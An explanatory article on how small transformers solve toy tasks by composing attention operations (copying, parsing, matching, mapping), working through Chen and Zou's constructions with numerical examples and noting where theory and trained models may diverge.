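# Breaking transformer tasks into basic attention operations: copying, parsing, matching and mapping

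## Attention layers and the tasks used to study them

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and makes a prediction from it, often of the next symbol. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models descend from it. Its characteristic part is the attention layer, in which each position in the sequence gathers information from other positions. A large model stacks dozens of these layers, and it is hard to tell what any one of them contributes. Some theorists therefore study very small transformers on very simple tasks to learn which elementary steps the layers carry out and how many layers a task needs.

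For the input "A=1 B=2 A=", the right answer is 1, because the sequence pairs A with 1 and B with 2 and then repeats A. To answer correctly, a network has to identify A as the symbol being asked about, find the earlier A, and retrieve the symbol after its equals sign. The network must give its answer at the last position, but the symbol there is an equals sign identical to the two before it. The symbol 1 doesn't by itself show that it was paired with A, either. Storing "A goes with 1" in the network's weights would not help, since the next input may be "A=2 B=1 A=", where the answer is 2. The network therefore has to move information between positions, and choose which position to draw on based on what the sequence contains.

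### What an attention layer computes

The network receives its input as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. The example has eight tokens, one for each letter, digit and equals sign. A table of embeddings turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Since a token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, "A=1" and "1=A" would give the network the same three vectors, with nothing to mark their order. A positional encoding, a second vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence, marks the order. Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of 512 numbers and added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding.

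Each layer then computes an update for every position and adds it to the vector already there. Because of this addition, called the residual connection, the vector at each position is the sum of the original embedding and every update so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel through which later layers can read what earlier ones wrote. Information stays in the stream unless a layer subtracts it.

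An attention layer consists of one or more attention heads working in parallel. Write hᵢ for the current vector at position i. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ = W_Q hᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K hᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V hᵢ. The amount that position i draws from position j depends on how well the query of i agrees with the key of j:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₜ exp(qᵢ·kₜ / √d)

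Here d is the length of the key vectors, and t runs over all the positions that i may draw on. The head then collects the values in these proportions:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Dividing the scores by √d offsets the growth of dot products in vectors with more dimensions. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this scaling, large scores would push the softmax into a region where training gets almost no signal. The full table of weights aᵢⱼ is the head's attention map. In matrix form, with one row per position, the whole computation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

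A last matrix, W_O, turns the collected values into the update. The original paper describes this as stacking the outputs of all heads and multiplying the stack once. Elhage and colleagues point out that giving each head its own block of W_O and adding up the results comes to the same thing, so one can study the heads one at a time. What a single head adds at position i is then

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) hⱼ

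and this expression contains two separate choices. Where the head looks depends on the query and key matrices alone, through the weights aᵢⱼ. What it writes depends on the value and output matrices alone, through the product W_O W_V. Once the head has settled on a source position, the content it brings back is the same whichever position receives it; only the strength varies.

The separation has visible effects in one-layer language models, where Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend to an earlier word and raise the probability of certain continuations. If such a head supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also support "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its output from "keep" favours both "mind" and "bay". They also describe a thought experiment in which one runs an attention-only transformer, records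 its attention maps, and runs it again with those maps held fixed. On the second run the output is a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity in such a model is in determining where the heads attend.

In "A=1 B=2 A=", a head at the last position should attend to the 1 and write "1". Writing it is easy, but attending to the right position is hard because at first neither the final equals sign nor the 1 carries any information about A that a query and a key could use to match.

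### The simplified model of Chen and Zou

Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, study how the number of attention layers limits the tasks a transformer can do. To make proofs possible they cut the architecture down. With m heads, one layer of their model computes

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + (1/m) Σ_heads Σⱼ max(0, qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ

(Their formula uses K for the receiving position and Q for the source; the version here follows the usual naming.) After the last layer, a linear classifier multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the prediction.

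| | Original transformer | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Softmax: positive, with sum one | ReLU: negative scores become zero, no fixed total |
| Positions | Sine and cosine values added to the embedding | One-hot code in entries of its own |
| After each attention layer | A feed-forward network (MLP) | Nothing |
| Layer normalization | Yes | No |
| Access to later positions | Yes in the encoder, no in the decoder | Yes |
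| Output | A probability for every token in the vocabulary | The top-scoring label, read at the last position |

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, x). Suppose a head's scores for three positions are 2, 0 and −1. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, while ReLU gives 2, 0 and 0. A ReLU head can therefore give a position zero weight, and if no score is positive, its output is zero. A softmax head's weights always sum to one, though a large enough gap between scores can bring a position's weight close to zero. The two kinds of attention therefore differ enough that a proof about one doesn't carry over to the other without further argument.

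One-hot positions are also a convenience. Position 0 gets the code 1, 0, 0, …, position 1 gets 0, 1, 0, …, and so on. The codes of two different positions have a dot product of zero, so a head can select any exact place in the sequence. Token and position also stay in separate entries of the vector, whereas the original design adds them together. However, a sequence of n tokens needs n entries for position alone, so the model's width grows with the length of its input, and weights built for one length do not fit another.

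Leaving out the MLPs is the largest change. Chen and Zou drop them to keep them from distorting the analysis of attention. Elhage and colleagues also left them out, partly because they had had little success in understanding MLPs, and they call this a major weakness of their work. An MLP works on each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions, but it can transform what has arrived. A full transformer may therefore need fewer attention layers than the stripped-down model.

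The simplified model also has no mask, so the first A in the example can attend to the 1 on its right. A typical language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it sets attention weights on later tokens to zero.

### Four toy tasks

Chen and Zou test this model on four tasks of increasing difficulty. In each task, the input ends with a special token, written "=" here, and the network must give its answer at that token.

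In sequence classification, every sequence has its own label. With the alphabet a, b, c and sequences of length two, aa gets label 1, bb gets 2, cc gets 3, ab gets 4, and so on for all nine sequences. The labels follow no pattern, so the network must tell all the sequences apart.

The opening example is an in-context question answering task. The input lists k different questions, each followed by "=" and an answer, and then repeats one of the questions. It is 3k + 2 tokens long, or eight tokens for two pairs. Which answer goes with which question changes from input to input. With 100 possible questions and 100 possible answers, even two pairs allow about 196 million different inputs.

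In template matching, the task is to classify a sequence by its pattern, regardless of which symbols fill it. A template is a string of wildcards such as αα or αβ. A sequence fits a template if it can be made by replacing each wildcard with a symbol, using different symbols for different wildcards. So aa, bb and cc fit αα and get label 1, while the other sequences, such as ab, ba and ac, fit αβ and get label 2. These are the same nine sequences as in the classification example, but now ab and ba share a label. The task comes from *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024), where templates may also contain ordinary symbols. For example, QQRST fits the template ααβST, but QQQST does not.

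In-context template matching combines the two preceding tasks. The questions are now short sequences, and the final question has the same pattern as an earlier one, though its symbols may differ. Given "aa=1 ab=2 bb=", the answer is 1, because bb has the same pattern as aa. If the input ends in "ba=" instead, the answer is 2.

Chen and Zou call the abilities behind these tasks memorization, reasoning, generalization and contextual generalization, in that order. These names make the tasks sound much grander than they are. "Reasoning" is a single lookup in a list. "Generalization" means that some setting of the weights labels every sequence of a template correctly, and the definition doesn't consider what the network saw in training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues use the word in a more demanding sense, in which a network trained only on AA, BB, AB and BA must correctly label CC and CD, whose symbols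 it has never seen. A theorem that two layers suffice for Chen and Zou's "reasoning" shows only that two layers suffice for a lookup, so the plain task names are safer.

### Three claims to keep apart

Chen and Zou argue that a single attention layer can perform any one of four simple operations, which they call copying, parsing, matching and mapping. Stacked layers perform these operations in sequence, and so solve tasks that a single layer cannot.

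Chen and Zou's theorems address whether some configuration of the weights gets every example right, which they state is independent of the training process. The theorems don't show that training will find such weights, or that large language models work this way when they meet similar problems in ordinary text. Chen and Zou also trained small models and inspected the attention maps, which provides empirical evidence separate from the theorems.

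A transformer may be able to express a task but still be hard to train on it. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) gives the example of parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A softmax transformer can express parity, but training one to high accuracy seems extremely difficult. Most theory still focuses on whether solutions exist. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) observe that a large body of work relies on handcrafted weights or complexity arguments, and that few researchers have asked whether such solutions are learnable.

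In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) make the most direct comparison so far, testing the predictions of seven general theories of transformers against experiments. They found that predictions of "hard" held up much more often than predictions of "easy". They attribute this to "easy" predictions often relying on hand-made constructions that training may never reach. One of their tasks, k-hop, resembles the opening example. The network performs a lookup k times, using each result as the key for the next. Five of the six applicable theories predict that one, two and three hops are easy. Small transformers with four attention layers, trained from scratch on up to 65,536 examples, learned one hop but failed at two and three hops as inputs grew longer. More data or another training recipe might change that result.

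Small models are also unreliable stand-ins for large ones. Altabaa and colleagues gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and none reached the pass mark at the largest input size, even on one hop. The small models could decide which of two symbols was in the majority and the language models could not, but only the language models could check whether a graph contained a given edge. These tests measure accuracy, not how a model arrives at an answer. A language model that passes may or may not be using copying and matching, and one that fails on 128 items may still use them on ten. Only studying the model's internals, for example by removing an attention head or changing its output, can distinguish these possibilities.

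## Four operations a single attention layer can perform

Finding copying or matching inside a trained network requires knowing what weights would produce it. Chen and Zou give one set of such weights for their simplified model. They name the four operations while solving the toy tasks and work out the weights in the proofs, rather than defining each operation separately. The operations differ in how a head scores pairs of positions and in what it then outputs.

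The query and key matrices of a head only ever act together, so one can merge them into a single matrix M = W_QᵀW_K. The score that position i gives to position j is then hᵢᵀ M hⱼ. In the simplified model each vector h consists of token entries x, position entries p and some empty entries, so the score splits into four parts:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ M_tt xⱼ + xᵢᵀ M_tp pⱼ + pᵢᵀ M_pt xⱼ + pᵢᵀ M_pp pⱼ

Here M_tt is the block of M that links token entries to each other, M_tp the block that links token entries to position entries, and so on. The first part compares the two tokens, and the last compares their positions. The middle two each compare one token with the other's position, and the constructions below leave them at zero. Because the position codes are one-hot, the last part is the entry of M_pp in row i and column j, so the weights can set the score for each pair of positions separately.

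### Copying

Copying uses only this last part. Take any table T with no negative entries, set M_pp = T, and set the other blocks to zero. The score of i for j is then Tᵢⱼ, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so the head's attention map is T whatever tokens the input contains. Chen and Zou call this "instructive attention" and prove that one layer can produce any map of this kind. A softmax head can only approximate such a table, and only if the table's rows sum to one.

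Number the positions of "A=1 B=2 A=" from 0 to 7. To bring each question together with its answer, Chen and Zou let every position draw on the others in its group, with weight 1. The first two groups have three positions each and the last has two, so the map consists of these blocks along the diagonal, with zeros everywhere else:

| Group of three | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
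| Position 0 draws | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Position 1 draws | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Position 2 draws | 1 | 1 | 0 |

| Group of two | Position 6 | Position 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Position 6 draws | 0 | 1 |
| Position 7 draws | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero because the residual connection already keeps each position's own vector. The value matrix is the identity, so the head adds the selected vectors unchanged. Suppose the token entries stand for A, B, =, 1 and 2, in that order. Position 2 starts as (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), since it holds the token 1. It receives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) from position 0 and (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) from position 1, and ends as (1, 0, 1, 1, 0). The final equals sign starts as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), receives the A before it, and ends as (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). For the input "B=2 A=1 B=", only the content would change, and the attention map would be the same.

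Adding vectors loses some information. After this layer, positions 0, 1 and 2 all hold the same sum, which doesn't show whether A came before or after 1. This does no harm here because questions and answers have separate entries in the vector. If the same symbols could serve as both, the network would need to write the copied token into separate entries. The identity value matrix also copies the position codes, which leaves all three positions with the code 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. A value matrix that passed on only the token entries would keep the position codes distinct.

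The same block of weights can also block attention between chosen positions. If a head compares tokens, a large negative number in row i and column j of M_pp pushes that pair's score below zero, and the ReLU removes it. (The printed proof has ∞ here where it needs −∞.) Chen and Zou call this "constrained attention", since the head still attends based on tokens, but only at positions the mask allows. They need it for inputs like "aa=1 ab=2 bb=", where the network must find the pattern of each question separately. Without a mask, a head that matches equal tokens would link the first a to itself, the a beside it, and the a in the second question. With one-hot tokens an equal pair scores 1, so an entry of −1 is enough to remove the link to the second question.

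#### Copying without one-hot positions

One-hot codes make all this easy, but they tie the weights to one input length. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, copy from the previous position with only four position features. Their inputs alternate between a vector x and a numerical label y, and the head has to bring each x to the position of its label. If one counts positions from 1, position k carries the numbers 1, k, k² and k³. The head forms the query and key

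query at k: (k³, k², k)

key at ℓ: (−1, 2ℓ + 2, −ℓ² − 2ℓ)

and their dot product simplifies to

k · (1 − (k − ℓ − 1)²)

The squared term is zero when ℓ is the position just before k, so the score there is k. At positions k and k − 2 the square is 1 and the score is zero. Positions further back score below zero. For k = 5, the scores of positions 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 0, 5, 0, −15 and −40, and the ReLU leaves only the 5. The attention in this model also divides each weight by k, so the remaining weight is exactly 1 at every position. A mask hides later positions, as in an ordinary language model. The value matrix uses only the entries that hold x, which are zero at label positions, so the layer copies nothing from a label to the next x.

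These weights work at any length, because "one place back" is the same rule at every position. They are less flexible than a full table T, which can send any position to any other. The numbers also grow quickly: at position 1,000 the query contains a billion, and terms of a billion or more cancel to leave a score of 1,000. The lemma assumes exact arithmetic, and a computer that rounded those terms to a few digits would lose the result.

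Guo and colleagues also looked for copying in 12-layer transformers that they had trained on such problems. In these problems, a fixed neural network first transforms each x, and the label depends on the transformed vector. They used linear probing, which tests whether an intermediate vector contains a quantity by trying to predict that quantity from it with linear regression. The transformed x appeared at its own position in the early layers, and at the position of its label only around layers 5 and 6, with larger errors. In a second experiment, each vector depended on the three before it. The transformed vector from one step back appeared at the current position, but those from further back did not. The order and selectivity in these results fit copying well. However, a probe can only detect that the information has arrived, not which head moved it or what rule that head used to choose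 its source.

### Matching

A matching head compares tokens and ignores their positions. Chen and Zou set M_tt to the identity matrix on the entries they want to compare, and everything else in M to zero. The score is then xᵢ · xⱼ, which for one-hot tokens is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise.

For the head to retrieve anything useful, each source has to hold both the thing to match and the thing to bring back. A copying layer can put them together, as it does in the network for in-context question answering. Suppose that three positions have two entries for the question (A, B) and two for the answer (1, 2):

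| Position | Question entries | Answer entries | Score from position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: A with answer 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1: B with answer 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 2: A, no answer yet | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The head at position 2 selects position 0 and also itself, since every token matches itself. With the identity as its value matrix, it adds both vectors to the one already there, which gives 3, 0 in the question entries and 1, 0 in the answer entries. A classifier that reads only the answer entries picks 1. The match with itself doesn't affect the result because position 2 had no answer to add. If the list contained A twice with different answers, the head would add both and produce a tie.

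A softmax head produces nearly the same result if the scores are large enough. Multiplying the identity block by 10 gives positions 0 and 2 a weight of almost exactly one half each, and position 1 a weight of about 0.00002. The answer entries are then about 0.5 and 0, so the answer is still 1.

The clean scores of 1 and 0 depend on one-hot tokens, which need one entry for every symbol in the vocabulary. Embeddings in large models have far fewer entries, so different tokens usually have small but nonzero dot products. If every embedding has length 1 and the dot product of two different ones never exceeds 0.3, an unrelated token could receive a weight of up to 0.3. Setting every entry of the position block M_pp to −0.5 lowers all scores by 0.5, so equal pairs keep a score of 0.5 and the ReLU sets the others to zero. Matching therefore works even when different tokens have nonzero dot products,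 as long as equal tokens score clearly higher than different ones.

### Parsing

Parsing replaces the symbols in a sequence with the pattern they form, so that ABAC and DEDF become the same input to the next layer. The head scores positions as in matching, with the identity in M_tt. Only the value matrix differs, with −1 on the diagonal for token entries and +1 for position entries. When the head finds equal tokens, it subtracts their token vectors and adds their position codes.

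For the template αβαγ, take the sequence ABAC. Each position keeps its own code through the residual connection and receives the codes of all positions that hold the same token, its own included:

| Position | Token | Own code | Codes received | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1000 | 1000 + 0010 | 2010 |
| 1 | B | 0100 | 0100 | 0200 |
| 2 | A | 0010 | 1000 + 0010 | 1020 |
| 3 | C | 0001 | 0001 | 0002 |

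The codes here leave out the entry for the final equals sign. The last column is a matrix with the rows 2010, 0200, 1020 and 0002. It has 2s on the diagonal, and elsewhere a 1 where two positions hold the same token and a 0 where they do not. The matrix does not depend on which letters are used. With 100 symbols there are 100 million sequences of length four, but only 15 templates and therefore 15 matrices.

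Different templates give different matrices, because some pair of positions agrees in one template but not in the other. These matrices also can't be multiples of each other, since both have 2 on the diagonal and the factor would have to be 1. Chen and Zou need this second property so that the next layer can distinguish the templates.

Their formula for the result also shows the token entries as zero, which is correct only for tokens that occur once. A token that occurs m times matches m positions, so the head subtracts its vector m times from each position that holds it once. In ABAC, both A positions end up with −A in their token entries, while in DEDF both D positions end up with −D. The two sequences therefore still differ in their token entries, even though their position entries agree.

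The slip is easy to fix. The final classifier can give zero weight to the token entries, or the second layer can read only the position entries. Either way, the subtraction is unnecessary, and the value matrix can just pass on the position codes. A second head could actually empty the token entries by having each position attend only to itself and subtract its own token once. So a two-layer solution still exists. The slip matters more to anyone looking for parsing in a trained model, because a layer that has computed the symbols' pattern may still contain the symbols.

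### Mapping

Mapping gathers the whole sequence into the vector at the last position so that a linear classifier can label it. Chen and Zou use one head for each position, because adding up the tokens would give "ab" and "ba" the same sum. Head 0 copies the token at position 0 into the first slot of the final vector, head 1 copies the token at position 1 into the second slot, and so on. Every head uses instructive attention with a single 1 in the last row of its attention map. Another head subtracts what the residual connection left at the last position. The model averages over its n heads, so each value matrix is multiplied by n to compensate.

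With a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1), the two sequences now give

ab → (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)

ba → (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0)

The tokens do not have to be one-hot, as long as no token vector is a multiple of another. This condition ensures that two sequences that differ in any position have vectors that point in different directions.

#### Why a linear classifier can separate the sequences

The classifier has one set of weights for each label. Write v_s for the vector of sequence s, and give label s the weights

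w_s = v_s / ‖v_s‖

which is the same vector scaled to length 1. The score of sequence s for label t is then

v_s · w_t = ‖v_s‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between v_s and v_t. For the sequence's own label the angle is zero and the score is ‖v_s‖. For every other label the cosine is less than 1, because the two vectors don't point in the same direction, and the score is lower. Every sequence therefore scores highest on its own label. In the example, "ab" scores about 1.41 on its own label, about 0.71 on the label of "aa", with which it shares one position, and 0 on the label of "ba".

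Chen and Zou prove the same thing with a longer proof that adds the labels one at a time. Each new label starts with a copy of the weights of the existing label that scores highest on the new vector. A small change to the copy then makes the new label score highest on the new vector, while the old label still scores highest on the old one. Both proofs need only that no two vectors are parallel. There can be more vectors than entries in each vector. For example, the nine two-letter sequences over a, b and c have vectors with six entries each. The paper's main text describes the vectors as linearly independent, which nine vectors with six entries can't be as a set, but the lemma requires only that each pair be independent.

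This guarantee holds when every sequence has its own label, but vectors with different directions are not enough when several sequences must share a label, as in template matching.

#### Mapping with a single head

Storing six tokens from a vocabulary of 500 in separate slots would take a vector of 3,000 entries. In Chen and Zou's experiment on memorizing such sequences, one-layer networks performed well with vectors of only 508 entries, so they cannot have used slots of this kind.

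For sequences that a first layer has already parsed, Chen and Zou give a more compact solution with one head. The last position draws on the earlier ones with weights that are powers of three. For four positions these are 27, 9, 3 and 1. Since the entries of a parsed sequence are only ever 0, 1 or 2, each row of the matrix then turns into a number in base 3, and two different rows can never give the same number. For αβαγ this works out as

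| Row | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2·27 + 0·9 + 1·3 + 0·1 | 57 |
| 0200 | 0·27 + 2·9 + 0·3 + 0·1 | 18 |
| 1020 | 1·27 + 0·9 + 2·3 + 0·1 | 33 |
| 0002 | 0·27 + 0·9 + 0·3 + 2·1 | 2 |

The position entries of the final vector are 57, 18, 33 and 2, followed by a 2 that the equals sign had from the first layer. Because this last entry is 2 for every template, two different vectors can't be multiples of each other. The classifier described above can then give each template its own label.

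The trick also works on sequences that no layer has parsed, provided the tokens are one-hot. Powers of two are enough as weights because the entries are only 0 or 1. With weights 2 and 1, "ab" gives (2, 1, 0), "ba" gives (1, 2, 0) and "aa" gives (3, 0, 0). The entries add up to 3, so no two different vectors are parallel. One head and 508 entries are therefore enough in principle to distinguish all sequences in the memorization experiment, though this doesn't show which method the trained networks found.

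Packing a sequence into a few large numbers creates a precision problem that the proofs do not address. For length ten, the template in which all symbols differ and the one in which only the last two are equal have base-3 vectors that point in almost the same direction. With the normalized weights, a sequence of the first kind scores about 41,754 on its own label and only about 0.0001 less on the other. Standard 32-bit numbers of that size are about 0.004 apart, so they could not reliably distinguish the two scores. Classifier weights that amplify the smaller entries would widen the gap. Separate slots avoid the problem but require more heads and longer vectors.

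### Where the heads look and what they write

Elhage and colleagues separated the choice of where a head looks from the choice of what it writes. If one reads Chen and Zou's weights in the same way, the four operations fall into a simple scheme:

| Operation | How the head selects positions | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | By place: a fixed table in M_pp | The content of the selected positions |
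| Matching | By content: the identity in M_tt | The content stored at the matching positions |
| Parsing | By content: the identity in M_tt | The places of the matching positions |
| Mapping | By place: a fixed table in M_pp | The content of all positions, with a slot or a weight for each place |

This arrangement is an interpretation of the constructions and doesn't appear in the paper. It suggests that the four operations are less basic than their separate names imply. Mapping consists of copying into one position, keeping the copies distinct, and applying a classifier. Parsing and matching select positions by the same rule. The matching layer that Chen and Zou build uses the identity as its value matrix, so it retrieves position codes along with the answer. Those codes don't affect the result, but only because the classifier doesn't use them.

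The table omits one combination, a head that selects by place and writes places. Such a head would add the same vector for every input, so its output would carry no information about the sequence. Some heads also fit none of the rows. The constrained attention in the network for "aa=1 ab=2 bb=" selects by place and content at once. The constructions leave the two middle parts of the score at zero, but using them would allow a head in which only the equals sign attends to the first position. Other researchers have proposed different sets of basic operations.

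For the same input vectors, parsing and matching produce the same attention map, with a 1 for each pair of equal tokens and a 0 for each unequal pair. The map alone is therefore not enough to tell them apart, and one also has to examine the value matrix or find out which entries the next layer uses.

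## Solving harder tasks by stacking the operations

The first attention layer adds information to the vectors that the second layer reads, so the second layer can select positions using information that no single token carried at the start. A later head can use an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change which positions the later head attends to, while V-composition changes only the information it takes from them.

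### Copying, then matching

Theorem 5.3 of Chen and Zou covers in-context question answering. For any number k of question-answer pairs, some network with two attention layers and one head per layer answers every possible input correctly. Its vectors have d entries for the tokens and n for the positions, where n = 3k + 2 is the length of the input. For "A=1 B=2 A=", each vector has 13 entries: two for the questions, one for the equals sign, two for the answers and eight for the positions.

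The first layer copies, with each position drawing on the others in its group. Afterwards all positions in a group hold the same vector:

| Positions | Question entries (A, B) | Equals sign | Answer entries (1, 2) | Score from position 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 6, 7 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The second layer matches, and it compares only the question entries. Position 7 now holds A, so it gives weight 1 to all five positions that hold A, itself included. The value matrix is the identity, so the head adds up these five vectors. The residual connection keeps the vector that was already at position 7, which makes six:

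| Part of the vector | From positions 0, 1, 2 | From positions 6, 7 | Already there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Equals sign | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Answer 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Codes of positions 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Codes of positions 6, 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The classifier reads only the answer entries, which are 3 for "1" and 0 for "2", so it outputs 1. The coefficients 6 and 3 stay the same for a list of any length. The list never repeats a question, so exactly one group of three is a match and the others score zero.

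The first layer's output enters the second head through its queries, keys and values. The copied A supplies both the query at the final equals sign and the key at position 2, so the head could not match the two without it. The answers that the first layer copied to positions 0 and 1 matter less. If a mask hid later positions, as in an ordinary language model, positions 0 and 1 could not receive the 1 to their right. The head would then collect the answer from position 2 alone. The coefficients would be 6 and 1, and the output would still be correct.

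### The induction head

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves the token that followed it. In the sequence "A1B2A", an induction head at the last position finds the first A and retrieves 1. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term for heads they found in small trained models.

This also takes a copying step and a matching step. A head in the first layer attends one place back and writes the previous token into entries of its own, separate from those of the current token. A head in the second layer then compares the current token at its own position with the previous token stored at each other position:

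| Position | Token | Stored previous token | Score from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | B | 0 |
| 4 | A | 2 | 0 |

Only position 1 matches, so the head retrieves the token there. The first layer's output enters only the keys, so this is K-composition. If the current token has not occurred before, a ReLU head outputs zero. A softmax head must still attend to some token, and the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text, which has little effect on the prediction.

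Chen and Zou describe their second layer as an induction head, but a strict induction head would fail on "A=1 B=2 A=". The current token is an equals sign, and the two earlier equals signs were followed by different tokens, 1 and 2. Their network succeeds because its copying layer does more than shift tokens by one place. It copies the A to the final equals sign, and it copies each earlier question (A or B) past the equals sign to its answer.

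The definition also doesn't specify what to output when the current token has occurred several times before. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer weights, gives two versions. The first retrieves the most recent continuation by adding a small bonus to each score that grows with position, so that the rightmost match scores highest. The second counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens has occurred and outputs the most frequent continuation. In the example ACABDACDCA, the three earlier As are followed by C, B and C, so both versions output C at the final A. They differ at the last C, one position earlier, because the two earlier Cs are followed by A and then D. There the first version outputs D, while the second breaks the tie alphabetically and outputs A.

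A ReLU matching head without the bonus already does most of this counting. At the final A, the head adds the vector of C twice and the vector of B once, so a classifier that picks the largest entry outputs the most frequent continuation.

### Parsing, then mapping

According to Theorem 5.5, two layers with one head each also solve template matching, again with d + n entries. In this task, AAB and CCD must get the same label because both fit the template ααβ, though they share no letters. Each input is four tokens long, including the final equals sign.

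The parsing layer gives both inputs the same position entries:

| Position | First input | Second input | Position entries after parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | C | 2100 |
| 1 | A | C | 1200 |
| 2 | B | D | 0020 |
| 3 | = | = | 0002 |

The mapping layer gathers these codes at the equals sign, with the weights 9, 3 and 1:

9·(2, 1, 0, 0) + 3·(1, 2, 0, 0) + 1·(0, 0, 2, 0) = (21, 15, 2, 0)

The equals sign adds its own code through the residual connection, which gives (21, 15, 2, 2) for both inputs. The token entries may still differ, but the classifier gives them zero weight. There are five templates of length three. With one normalized weight vector per label, AAB and CCD get these scores:

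| Template | Final position entries | Score of AAB and CCD on this label |
|---|---|---|
| ααα | 22, 16, 14, 2 | 23.94 |
| **ααβ** | 21, 15, 2, 2 | **25.96** |
| αβα | 19, 6, 11, 2 | 22.54 |
| αββ | 18, 7, 5, 2 | 24.79 |
| αβγ | 18, 6, 2, 2 | 24.81 |

Chen and Zou used 210 symbols in their experiments on this task, so 43,890 sequences fit the template ααβ. Because this network gives them all the same vector, it needs only one set of classifier weights for the template, whereas the network for sequence classification would need one for each sequence.

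In question answering, the first layer follows a fixed table and the second selects by content. Template matching reverses this order, so the parsed codes enter the second head only as values (V-composition) and do not affect where it attends.

### Parsing, copying and matching

In-context template matching needs both abilities. For inputs such as "aa=1 ab=2 bb=", Theorem 5.6 gives a network with three layers and up to 2l heads per layer, where l is the template length. Its vectors have d + n + l + 2 entries.

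The first layer parses each question separately, using a mask that blocks attention between groups. For each letter, it writes a row showing which places in the same question hold that letter. These rows go into unused entries, so the position codes stay intact. The rows are 11 and 11 for both aa and bb, and 10 and 01 for ab.

The second layer follows a fixed table and has two jobs. Each stored letter receives the answer of its group. It also receives the row of the query letter in the same place, but with a minus sign, because the value matrix has −1 on the diagonal for those entries. What remains is the difference between the two patterns:

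| Stored letter | Its row | Row of the query letter | Difference | Answer received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First a of aa | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Second a of aa | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| a of ab | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | 2 |
| b of ab | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | −1, 0 | 2 |

A stored question has the same template as the query exactly when all its differences are zero. The last position collects all the answers, so its answer entries are (1, 1). It also collects the rows of the query with a minus sign, which gives (−2, −2). These numbers are never zero, because each letter equals at least itself.

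The third layer detects differences. Each head multiplies one pattern entry of the last position by the same entry of each stored letter. A difference can be positive or negative, and the ReLU removes negative scores, so each of the l entries needs one head for each sign, or 2l heads in total. In the example, one head gives the a of ab a score of (−2)·(−1) = 2, and another gives the b of ab the same score. Both heads subtract the answer 2. Averaging over the four heads leaves it subtracted exactly once, which changes the answer entries from (1, 1) to (1, 0). A mask must keep the last position from attending to itself, or it would also subtract the answers it has collected.

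Chen and Zou write the result as

Σᵢ aᵢ − Σ_{i ≠ r} γᵢ aᵢ

where aᵢ is the vector of answer i, r is the question with the right template, and every γᵢ is at least 1. Any positive γᵢ would do. If the query is "ba" instead, the heads subtract only half of the answer 1, which leaves (0.5, 1), and the classifier correctly picks 2. The first sum is necessary because the network can choose from more answers than the input lists. If the third layer only subtracted, the right answer would end at zero, level with every answer that the input does not contain.

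Chen and Zou call this procedure parsing, copying and matching, but only "parsing" fits well. The second layer copies by position, but its subtraction already makes the comparison expected of a matching layer. The third layer then selects the positions that do not match and removes their answers. Its attention pattern is therefore the reverse of a matching head's, with positive weights on ab and none on aa, although aa supplies the answer.

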